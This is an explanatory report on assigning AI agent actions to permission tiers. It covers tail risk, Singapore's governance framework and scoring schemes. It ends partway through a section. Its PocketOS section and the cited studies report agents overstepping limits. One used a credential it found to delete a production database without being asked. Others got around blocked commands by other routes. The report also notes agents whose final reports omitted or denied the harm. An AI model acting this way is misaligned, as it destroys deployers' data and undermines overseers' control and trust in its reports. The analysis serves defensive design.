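# Sorting AI agent actions into risk tiers when rare failures are very costly

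## What action tiers are and why average loss can mislead

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages, running code or making payments. The organisation or person that puts an agent to work (the deployer) decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. An action tier is a group of actions that share one of these rules. Deployers mostly assign actions to tiers by how much harm a mistake could do. This is fairly easy for reading a file or wiring a million dollars, but harder for an action that can succeed ten thousand times in a row and still destroy the business with a single failure.

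The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from the AI company Anthropic that stresses a language model directing its own steps. The most useful definition for permissions comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, which defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act.

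### How a permission rule attaches to an action

Each action an agent takes is a tool call. The model produces a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as a file, a recipient or an amount. Ordinary software around the model compares the call with the deployer's permission rules, then runs it, holds it or refuses it.

Most schemes use some mix of four rules. "Act alone" lets the call run, and "act and log" also leaves a record that a person can read later. "Ask first" pauses the agent until someone approves, and "never act" blocks the call regardless of the agent's reasons. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets an agent search the web and read files with only a log, has it notify the user when it saves a draft email, and requires approval before anything irreversible or expensive.

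The order in which the software checks the rules also matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, check prohibitions first, then the list of approved low-risk actions, and send the rest to a person. A call that matches both lists is therefore blocked, and a call that nobody foresaw goes to a person instead of running by default. Huang and Zhou also warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start clicking "approve" by reflex. Tiers are partly a way to limit how many requests people review, although sending them every call would be simpler.

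*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents built from small language models, sorts tool calls into four tiers, R0 to R3, by reversibility and blast radius (how far the damage from one failure can spread). Searching a calendar is R0, writing an unsent draft is R1, and sending an email to an outside recipient is R2. Tiers have to be assigned by a call's arguments as well as its tool name, because a bulk deletion with a narrow filter and one with no filter use the same tool but belong in different tiers.

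*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner cyber-security agencies, says the system's designers or operators should set the boundaries between tiers, and explicitly rules out leaving this to the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds another option, in which the software learns the thresholds from the user, so that someone who always approves web searches is no longer asked about them. This seems fine for web searches but much worse for payments, because a long run of approvals is good evidence about the usual outcome and almost none about the rare one.

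### Severity, likelihood, reversibility and blast radius

Severity is how much harm an action does if it goes wrong, regardless of how likely that is. A mistaken payment of $50,000 is equally severe whether it happens weekly or once a century.

Likelihood needs a unit, since the chance of harm per call and per working day can differ enormously. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve System researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) write the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. If h is 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes 100 steps before anyone checks them has a 9.5% chance of taking at least one harmful action.

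Reversibility is whether, and at what cost, someone can undo the effect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the damage that hijacked agents do, makes this a question about the surroundings: does the environment offer an operation that restores the earlier state? The same deletion is reversible in a store that keeps old versions and final in one that doesn't. Nagaraj and Lee put a number on it. Their "recoverability" is the chance that someone detects the error in time, multiplied by the chance that the repair then works. Take a deletion that would cost $100,000, which staff notice in time nine times out of ten and can then repair eight times out of ten. Recoverability is 0.72 and the average cost drops to $28,000. (No single deletion costs $28,000, of course. If a repair is complete and free, the deployer loses nothing 72% of the time and the whole sum otherwise.)

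Blast radius is how many systems, records or people one failure can reach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for agents that companies build in-house, grades it from a single user, to a team or department, to the whole enterprise or the public. Nagaraj and Lee would also count permissions that the agent holds but never uses, since an attack can activate them.

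These properties can combine in ordinary settings. In August, ASD (2026) reported on an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not approved the removal, it hurt a third party, and the agent could not reverse it.

How independently an agent works is separate from how much harm its actions can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action, mainly by how reversible they are. By that ranking alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval, but access to sensitive data can change that comparison.

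Most agent actions appear to carry little risk. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents; 73% seemed to have a human in the loop somewhere and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The irreversible category includes emails to customers, so its actions range from trivial to grave, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The company cautions that such averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

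### Two actions that each cost a dollar a run

The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. The expected value of a loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Suppose action A fails once in 100 runs and costs $100 when it does. Action B fails once in 10 million runs and costs $10 million. Then:

- A: 1/100 × $100 = $1 per run
- B: 1/10,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $1 per run

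A deployer who looks only at expected value would pay up to a dollar per run to remove either risk and would put both actions in the same tier.

If the agent performs each action 100,000 times, independently, the expected total cost is $100,000 for both. A fails about 1,000 times, and its total cost falls between roughly $94,000 and $106,000 in 95% of cases, so the deployer can budget for it. B has a 99% chance of costing nothing and a 1% chance of costing $10 million or more, so its actual total is never close to $100,000.

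Expected value works well when the deployer can absorb any single loss and repeat the action often enough for the losses to even out. B would need about 10 billion runs for its total loss to be as steady, in proportion to its size, as A's was after 100,000 runs, and by then the deployer should expect to have paid out around $10 billion. Human approval may not prevent B's failures, because the reviewer would see about 10 million sound requests for every bad one.

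Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to multiplying probability by damage for the same reason. They define risk as a list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst case backwards gives a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. For one run, A's curve is flat at 1 in 100 and ends at $100, while B's is flat at 1 in 10 million and ends at $10 million. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is the same for both. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk, and the mean leaves out most of the information in it. They also propose using a family of curves, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. If B really fails once in a million runs, for example, its expected loss is $10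 instead of $1.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, defines risk as a function of a harm's size and likelihood. It doesn't require multiplying the two, so it allows measures of risk other than average loss.

### Heavy tails

In the example the deployer knows the odds. In practice someone has to estimate them from past losses, and how well that works depends on the shape of the loss distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The standard model is the Pareto law, which gives the probability S(x) that a loss exceeds x:

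S(x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m

Here m is the smallest loss that the law covers, and α, the tail index, sets how fast the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2^α, which is 2 when α = 1 and 8 when α = 3.

That is enough to see when an average exists. Each doubling makes losses twice as big and 2^α times rarer. If α is above 1, the rarity wins, the larger losses add less and less to the average, and the mean settles at αm/(α − 1). At α of 1 or below, every further doubling adds at least as much as the one before and the mean is infinite. The variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on squared losses, which grow fourfold with each doubling, so it is finite only when α is above 2. With m at $1,000:

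| α | Mean loss | Variance | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | Share of losses below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | finite | 1 in 1 billion | 70% |
| 2 | $2,000 | infinite | 1 in 1 million | 75% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | infinite | 1 in 32,000 | 81% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | infinite | 1 in 2,000 | 93% |
| 1 | infinite | undefined | 1 in 1,000 | all |

The last column shows why a sample average usually comes out too low. Nassim Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts 92% of observations below the true mean in the "80/20" pattern, where a fifth of the cases make up four-fifths of the total. Rare large losses raise the mean, and a short record probably doesn't contain them. With α = 1.1, half of all records of 100 losses have a largest loss below about $92,000. Those records average around $4,000, while the true mean is $11,000. More data eventually helps,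 but *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) describes the convergence for α between 1 and 2 as extremely slow.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb recommends estimating α from the whole record and calculating the mean from the formula. This is better than averaging the recorded losses because α carries information about losses that haven't happened yet. But when α is close to 1, a small error in estimating it still changes the mean a lot. The mean is $6,000 at α = 1.2 and $21,000 at α = 1.05, and few deployers will have enough data to tell those two values of α apart.

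No deployer can lose an infinite amount, and a cap on losses makes every mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on a guess about the worst case. With α = 0.5, the average loss is about $62,000 if losses are capped at $1 million and about $2 million if they are capped at $1 billion.

It is much less certain that losses from AI agents follow such a law. Nagaraj and Lee argue that harmful agent actions, like banks' operational losses, are rare and have heavy-tailed severity. But the numbers in their model are illustrative, and they leave calibrating it to real data as an open problem.

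### Measures for the bad cases

Risk managers also use measures that focus on bad outcomes. Value at risk is the loss that is exceeded with only a small stated probability, such as 5%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe value at risk as the least one loses in the worst 5% of cases, and expected shortfall as the average loss in those cases. They criticise value at risk because it doesn't measure how large losses get beyond the threshold.

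The choice of risk measure can change whether action A or B looks safer. Over 100,000 runs, A's value at risk at the 5% level is about $105,000, while B's is zero because B costs nothing in 99% of cases. By that measure, B is safer. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of runs, is about $106,500 for A and $2 million for B, which seems much closer to what a worried deployer wants to know. But because expected shortfall is still an average, it is also infinite under a Pareto law with α at or below 1.

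Ruin is a loss after which the deployer cannot continue, so later gains cannot make up for it. Whether a loss is ruinous depends on how much money the deployer has. One failure of B ruins a company with $5 million in the bank, while a company with $50 billion could reasonably treat A and B alike, unless it repeats B so often that the losses add up.

A deployer must decide how to sort actions into tiers, including how far severity alone should determine the tier when nobody can measure the likelihood of failure. It must also add up risks across many actions and agents, where separate failures may share a cause. Finally, it must judge when to change an agent's permissions. ASD advises expanding or reducing an agent's autonomy based on continuous evaluation, but this leaves open how much evidence is enough when the failure that matters may not appear in 100,000 runs. Each of the nine cases below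 answers part of these questions, and several are much older than AI agents.

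## Singapore's framework and a three-tier IT support agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, advises organisations that have to sort actions in this way. It first appeared in January, and the latest version, 1.5, came out in May. That version includes a case study of a company that divided its IT support tickets into three tiers. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks, so a newer version may follow.

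### What raises the risk, and which actions need approval

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists five factors that affect each:

| Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Access to outside systems, which the agent could overload or leak data to | Access to outside systems, through which attackers can reach the agent |
| How little error the task tolerates, and how critical the business processes behind it are | How much of the workflow the agent decides for itself |
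| Access to sensitive data, especially if the agent's memory lasts between sessions | How many steps and how much analysis the task takes |
| Whether the agent can change data or only read it, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether another company supplies or runs the agent, which limits what the deployer can see and control |
| How easily someone can reverse the agent's changes | How complex the whole system is, for example if several agents hand work to one another |

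Access to outside systems appears on both sides of the table because it raises both quantities. Reversibility covers more than restoring data. A database entry may be easy to change back, but the sale or contract it triggered may not be. IMDA does not weight the factors or set thresholds. Each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so two deployers could follow the framework carefully and put the same action in different tiers.

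The advice on approvals is more concrete. IMDA suggests that a person approve four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
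- Actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The first two depend on severity and reversibility and do not mention likelihood. Unusual behaviour is harder to handle with fixed tiers because the same call can be routine one day and strange another, so the deployer needs software that monitors the agent while it runs. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, put the advice more strongly in a reply to parliament, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Taken literally, and with IMDA's examples, that includes every email an agent sends.

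How long an approval lasts also matters. In one of the case studies, the Chinese technology company Tencent describes its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that project or command, so a single approval can let CodeBuddy run the command from then on without further approval. CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already approved.

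IMDA also recommends that deployers track how often reviewers reject or change proposals and how long they take, because low numbers may mean that reviewers are approving by reflex. The rejection rate is weak evidence on its own. If one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, for example, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a better test, in which the deployer occasionally slips in a harmless but incorrect proposal and blocks it before it can take effect. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 of these, their miss rate (the share of bad actions that a check lets through) is about 20%. If the logs show reflexive approval, the paper classifies the deployment as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

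IMDA prefers limits in the software around the agent to instructions in its prompt, because the agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. If an approver is unreachable, or no policy covers a new action, the default should be to refuse the action.

### The Dayos ticket agent

Dayos, a company headquartered in Singapore, sells software that automates back-office work. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

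| Tier | Share of tickets | Description | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
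| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | The agent does not act |

This is a sensible starting point, and probably simple enough for staff to apply consistently. The three questions leave out likelihood, which is part of IMDA's definition of risk. A new deployer has little choice, since it has no record of failures. But the scheme puts a fix that fails every week in the same tier as one that fails every decade, if the two failures would be equally bad.

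The published tiers also cover only three combinations of severity and reversibility. Locking every employee out for five minutes might be severe but fully reversible, while sending a supplier an email with a small error is trivial but irreversible, and the case study has no rule for either. The third question is ambiguous. If nobody can realistically review an action, one deployer might automate it because approval would be a formality, and another might forbid it for the same reason.

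Tier 1 and Tier 3 appear to overlap in at least one place, because granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, which is a Tier 3 example. An administrator can revoke access, but that doesn't retrieve the files that someone copied in the meantime. A password reset has a similar problem, because the user who confirms the result may be the attacker who asked for it. An audit every two weeks could find such a mistake after 13 days, or miss it entirely, since the reviewer looks only at a sample. Nagaraj and Lee's recoverability, which includes the chance of noticing an error in time, would therefore be well below 1 for some of these "fully reversible" tickets.

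Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error counts for any tier. It also has a commercial interest in these figures, which it repeats in a press release advertising the underlying product at $60,000 a year (Dayos, 2026). The 60/30/10 split illustrates one company's workload, but it counts tickets rather than potential losses, most of which could come from the last 10%. A new government test kit would produce more relevant evidence, because it checks whether agents respect their permissions and whether the safeguards work (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

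Dayos intends to reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in practice. Starting with a narrow scope is common advice. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, also began its rollout of coding assistants with low-risk systems.

### Twelve classes of action

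Dayos sorts requests, and each request may involve several actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* sorts the actions themselves:

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, memos | Full |
| A4 Recommend or route | Prioritise, escalate | Full |
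| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Place a hold, block a card | Partial |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
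| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create other agents, give them credentials | Amplifies risk |

The order also reflects consequences, which is presumably why blocking a card ranks above sending an email, even though the email is harder to undo. Altering permissions is near the top, so some of Dayos's automated access requests would rank among the riskiest actions on this list. Deleting data isn't among the examples, and it could count either as an internal write, which is reversible according to the list, or as an infrastructure change. The deletion at PocketOS, described in the next section, shows why the difference matters.

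A deployer lists the classes its agent may and may not use, and testers then check whether the agent's actual credentials match the lists. The paper doesn't turn a class into a score or a permission rule, and it also keeps test results separate. If the agent fails one required safety condition, the deployer cannot issue the reliability profile, even when average performance is high.

Elsewhere, the paper applies a minimum rule to the quality of the evidence. The profile covers the agent's autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and the evidence on each can be the deployer's own statement, its own test or an independent test. The overall evidence level is the lowest of the four. An agent with independently tested controls but an untested list of actions therefore gets the bottom level, regardless of how dangerous those actions are.

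### Twelve dimensions of risk

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates the agent as a whole on twelve dimensions, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Four concern what the agent can do and how far a failure spreads: action authority, system reach, reversibility and blast radius. Three concern data: its sensitivity, the routes by which it can leave, and the harm that can come from combining it. The other five are the agent's autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions trigger one another, how long its memory lasts and whether it controls other agents.

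ARC averages the ratings and then applies these rules:

- Tier 1 (low): every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium): the highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high): any rating is 3, or the agent works with no human role beyond monitoring.

Under the rules as written, the worst rating alone decides the tier, apart from the adjustments for autonomy. According to the paper, the average helps to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 is impossible without at least one rating of 2 or more.

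The paper tries the scheme on seven typical agents, with illustrative ratings. Four land in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even an autocomplete tool that only suggests code is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. An agent that executes payments is also in Tier 2, with a rating of 1 for action authority. That rating seems wrong, because the rubric defines a 1 as "read-only or advisory" and gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Correcting it would move the payment agent to Tier 3. Because the worst of the twelve ratings sets the tier, low ratings can't offset a serious one, but an agent can still be placed too low if the assessor gets the serious rating wrong.

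### Adding the ratings or taking the worst

An agent might draft a city's emergency alerts for an operator to send. It uses one system, public data and no memory, and a person approves every message. It might get the lowest rating (1) on ten of ARC's dimensions and the highest (3) on reversibility and blast radius, because an alert is irreversible and reaches everyone. Its ratings would add up to 10 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 16, on a scale from 12 to 36.

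Compare it with an office assistant that edits a department's shared documents and has a middling 2 on seven dimensions and a 1 on the other five. The table shows what happens if a deployer uses only the average, with ARC's cut-off of 1.5, or only the worst rating:

| Agent | Sum | Average | Tier by average | Tier by worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alerts | 16 | 1.33 | Low | High |
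| Office assistant | 19 | 1.58 | Medium | Medium |

The two methods rank the agents in opposite orders. With the average, an otherwise low-risk agent with two ratings of 3 always stays in the bottom tier, because it needs three such ratings to reach an average of 1.5. The worst-rating method seems to give the right answer here.

A sum fails because good ratings can offset bad ones. A short memory, for example, does not limit the damage from a false alarm. Adding ratings also treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose a bad message costs each recipient $20. The total is $20 for one person, $1,000 for a department of 50 and $10 million for a city of 500,000. These are rated 1, 2 and 3, so the sum gives the jump from $1,000 to $10 million the same weight as the jump from $20 to $1,000.

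Sums can also make a safe agent look dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, discuss an agent that reads and indexes company logs. It has 60 read-only tools, each worth half a point, and an impact score of 2 out of 10. A plain sum gives it 32 points, more than an agent that values collateral, which gets 29. Their alternative caps the tool score T at 20 and combines it with impact I, from 1 to 10, and autonomy A, from 1 to 5:

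R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The log indexer now gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well below the 15.2 needed for the middle tier, while the collateral agent gets 15.8. This fixes the problem of many harmless tools, but multiplying impact by autonomy creates another. An agent with an impact score of 9 and one tool, for wire transfers, gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 if a person approves every action, which is less than the log indexer gets. Even with maximum impact and the maximum tool score, an agent whose every action needs approval gets only 14 and stays in the lowest-risk tier. The formula in effect assumes that the approvals work, which IMDA tells deployers to test.

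### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

IMDA's two lists could easily lead a deployer to draw a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a likelihood above 1 in 1,000 runs counts as high, and so does a loss above $10,000. A risk is "low" if neither is high and "medium" if one is. Then:

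- A $9,000 loss that happens once in 1,100 runs is "low" and costs $8.18 per run on average.
- A $20,000 loss that happens once in a million runs is "medium" and costs $0.02 per run.

The grid ranks the second risk higher, although the first costs about 400 times as much. Cox found that matrices can be worse than random when severe events tend to be rare and frequent ones mild, which is the pattern most deployers would expect from their agents. He also showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks can fall in the same cell.

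Cox measures risk as probability times consequence, though, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that measure when a single loss can end the business. He shows that if every top-rated risk must have a higher expected loss than every bottom-rated one, no cell in the lowest row of likelihood can have the top rating, however severe the harm. Such a cell includes events so improbable that their expected loss is close to zero. A worst-rating rule is designed to break this condition, since it gives the most severe harms the top rating even when they are very unlikely.

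Who is right depends mostly on the deployer's finances. If one failure of action B from the previous section would ruin a company, giving B the top rating is reasonable. A company that could easily absorb the $10 million loss would make the mistake Cox describes if it worried about B while ignoring the $9,000 loss.

The practical defence of coarse tiers is that they take little effort and people can use them. A deployer rarely knows whether a failure has a chance of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, so a precise score would be mostly guesswork. It also doesn't need a full ranking, because it has only three or four permission rules to assign, and misordering two risks makes no difference if they get the same rule. Dayos could sort its tickets with three questions. Cox himself recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them, which is compatible with this defence.

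His complaint that different users can rate the same risk differently is harder to answer. ARC lists subjective scoring as a main limitation, and its payment agent is a good example. Deployers could reduce the problem by having two people rate each action separately and discussing any disagreements. They could also set a maximum probability of failure for each severity class, as aircraft regulators do, but most deployers lack the evidence about likelihood that this requires.

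### What a worst-case rule costs

A worst-case rule gets stricter with every dimension a deployer adds. If each of twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of the top rating, 72% of agents would land in the top tier. With three dimensions, it would be 27%. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, which lowers both figures, but four of ARC's seven examples still landed in the top tier. When most agents are in the top tier, reviewers can no longer use it to decide where to look, and if it requires approvals, it brings back the approval fatigue that tiers should prevent.

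The burden also depends on what the top tier requires. In ARC, it requires outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and perhaps board approval, which may delay or block a useful agent. The paper raises this objection, citing software that records medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service. The health service adopted the software despite its high-risk features, and the paper credits it with large gains in efficiency. The paper replies that early strictness leads to better guardrails and to products that survive later regulation. This may be true, but the paper offers no data to support it.

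Dayos bans the agent from its top tier, so people do 10% of the tickets without it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse the agent would be than an engineer, who also breaks things sometimes. Suppose the agent would save $200 of labour per ticket and a failure costs $2 million. The ban then saves money on average if the agent's failure rate is more than 1 in 10,000 above the engineer's. With 100 such tickets a month, that is one extra failure in about eight years. At that rate, Dayos would have an 89% chance of seeing no extra failure in the first year without the ban, so a trial without one would be weak evidence about whether to keep the ban.

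Some worst-case rules require far fewer interruptions. About one tool call in 125 looked irreversible in Anthropic's data, so an agent that asked a person only about those calls would rarely stop. An agent that answers customers' emails, however, would have to ask before sending every message.

Deployers can probably avoid much of the burden by applying the rule to individual actions instead of whole agents, and only to severity, reversibility and blast radius. ARC's typical tool-using agent is in Tier 3 solely because it reaches outside systems and has several routes by which data can leave. Applying the rule to the whole agent puts the heaviest controls on all its work, including harmless searches, while applying it to each action could let the agent read and draft freely and stop it only when it sends something out. Someone would still have to look at how actions combine. *Agent Reliability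 Profiles in Financial Services* describes one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it, and recommends classifying and testing the chain as a whole.

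## The PocketOS database deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, before he had the data back.

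### From a test system to the live database

Crane describes this sequence:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing.
2. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were not the ones the system expected.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
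4. It looked for an access token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too.
5. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production (live) database. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
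6. The volume also contained its own backups, so they disappeared with it.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway had restored it within about 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

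The 30 hours usually given as the length of the outage seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post about it. By the time he wrote the post, PocketOS was running again with three months of data missing. The missing data came back on Sunday, so customers lacked current records for up to two days. Crane's post, dated Saturday, April 25, puts the deletion on the previous afternoon, but Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25".

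Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups.

### How far to trust the account

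The two companies agree about the command, the token and the recovery, but not about who was at fault. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, though he admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes restrict where commands can run, such as in one project or environment, rather than which commands can run. A token for managing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

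The reason for the deletion is much less certain. When Crane asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rule against destructive commands. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the outcome was known, and agents' accounts of their own actions are often wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm.

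*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring such losses, lists records that would strengthen the evidence, including the agent's prompts, plan and tool calls, and the logs for the credential and the backups. For setting tiers, though, the agent's reasons matter less than the token's permissions, which nobody disputes.

### Severity depends on what the agent can reach

A deployer who assigned tiers by task would probably have let this agent act alone, since the worst result of a mistake in staging is a broken test system. Once the agent had the token, a mistake could delete everything in the Railway account, even though the agent's task and reliability hadn't changed. An action's tier therefore has to depend on the worst damage it could do with any credential the agent can find.

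Assigning tiers by tool name would not have helped much either, because the agent sent the deletion as an ordinary web request from the command line, which coding agents use all the time. Software that checked the whole request could have detected that it deleted a volume, but the volume's ID didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. The software would have had to look up the ID or treat the request as the most harmful one the token allowed. The second option is the safer default, though it would require some unnecessary approvals for test volumes.

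It is hard to say how often agents use credentials they come across, but *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) offers some evidence. The researchers gave small language models ordinary database tasks with restricted permissions, and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. But few of them saw the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These models are far weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the percentages may not carry over, but the PocketOS agent also met an obstacle, found a credential and used it.

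Written rules seem to be weak protection. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules covered destructive commands. When Wang and colleagues tested incidents that their models had often repeated, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule, compared with 85% to 98% when it didn't.

They recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent cannot use. If the only token the agent could reach had been limited to staging, PocketOS would have lost only a test disk from the same wrong guess. Some agents need production access because their job is to release software, and for them the alternative is to require approval for their actions. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused no harm in 135 sessions. However, one model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished its task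 in only 7 of 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The simulated user never got tired and approved only what the task had asked for.

### Harmless steps that add up

Searching a folder and reading a file are bottom-tier actions in almost any scheme, but at PocketOS they gave the agent the power to delete the database. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) uses the term "tier laundering" for a series of low-tier actions that together produce a higher-tier outcome. In the paper's example, an agent reads a credentials file, then sends its contents out in 25 small web requests. Each step is allowed, although together they are a data theft that should have needed approval or been impossible.

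PocketOS fits this description only in part. The last command was severe on its own, so a check on that command would have been enough. Kaya and colleagues observed something closer to laundering when they asked agents to free disk space but blocked the commands that empty or drop a table. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent was refused and then removed rows from the same table with the ordinary delete command, which its permissions allowed.

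Bahidika proposes, but did not test, software that keeps running totals of an agent's recent changes, outside contacts and reads of sensitive data. If a total passes a threshold, or the recent actions match a known pattern, the next action moves to a higher tier. Totals help when harm builds up slowly. An agent that may delete 50 records an hour without approval can delete 1,200 between daily backups, so the deployer should choose the tier based on the loss of 1,200 records. Totals would probably have missed the PocketOS deletion, where one token and one deletion were enough. A pattern such as "reads a credential, then uses it on an outside service" would have matched, but it also describes a coding agent releasing software normally, so it might cause many false alarms.

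The paper does include a pilot, which sorts 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, into four tiers:

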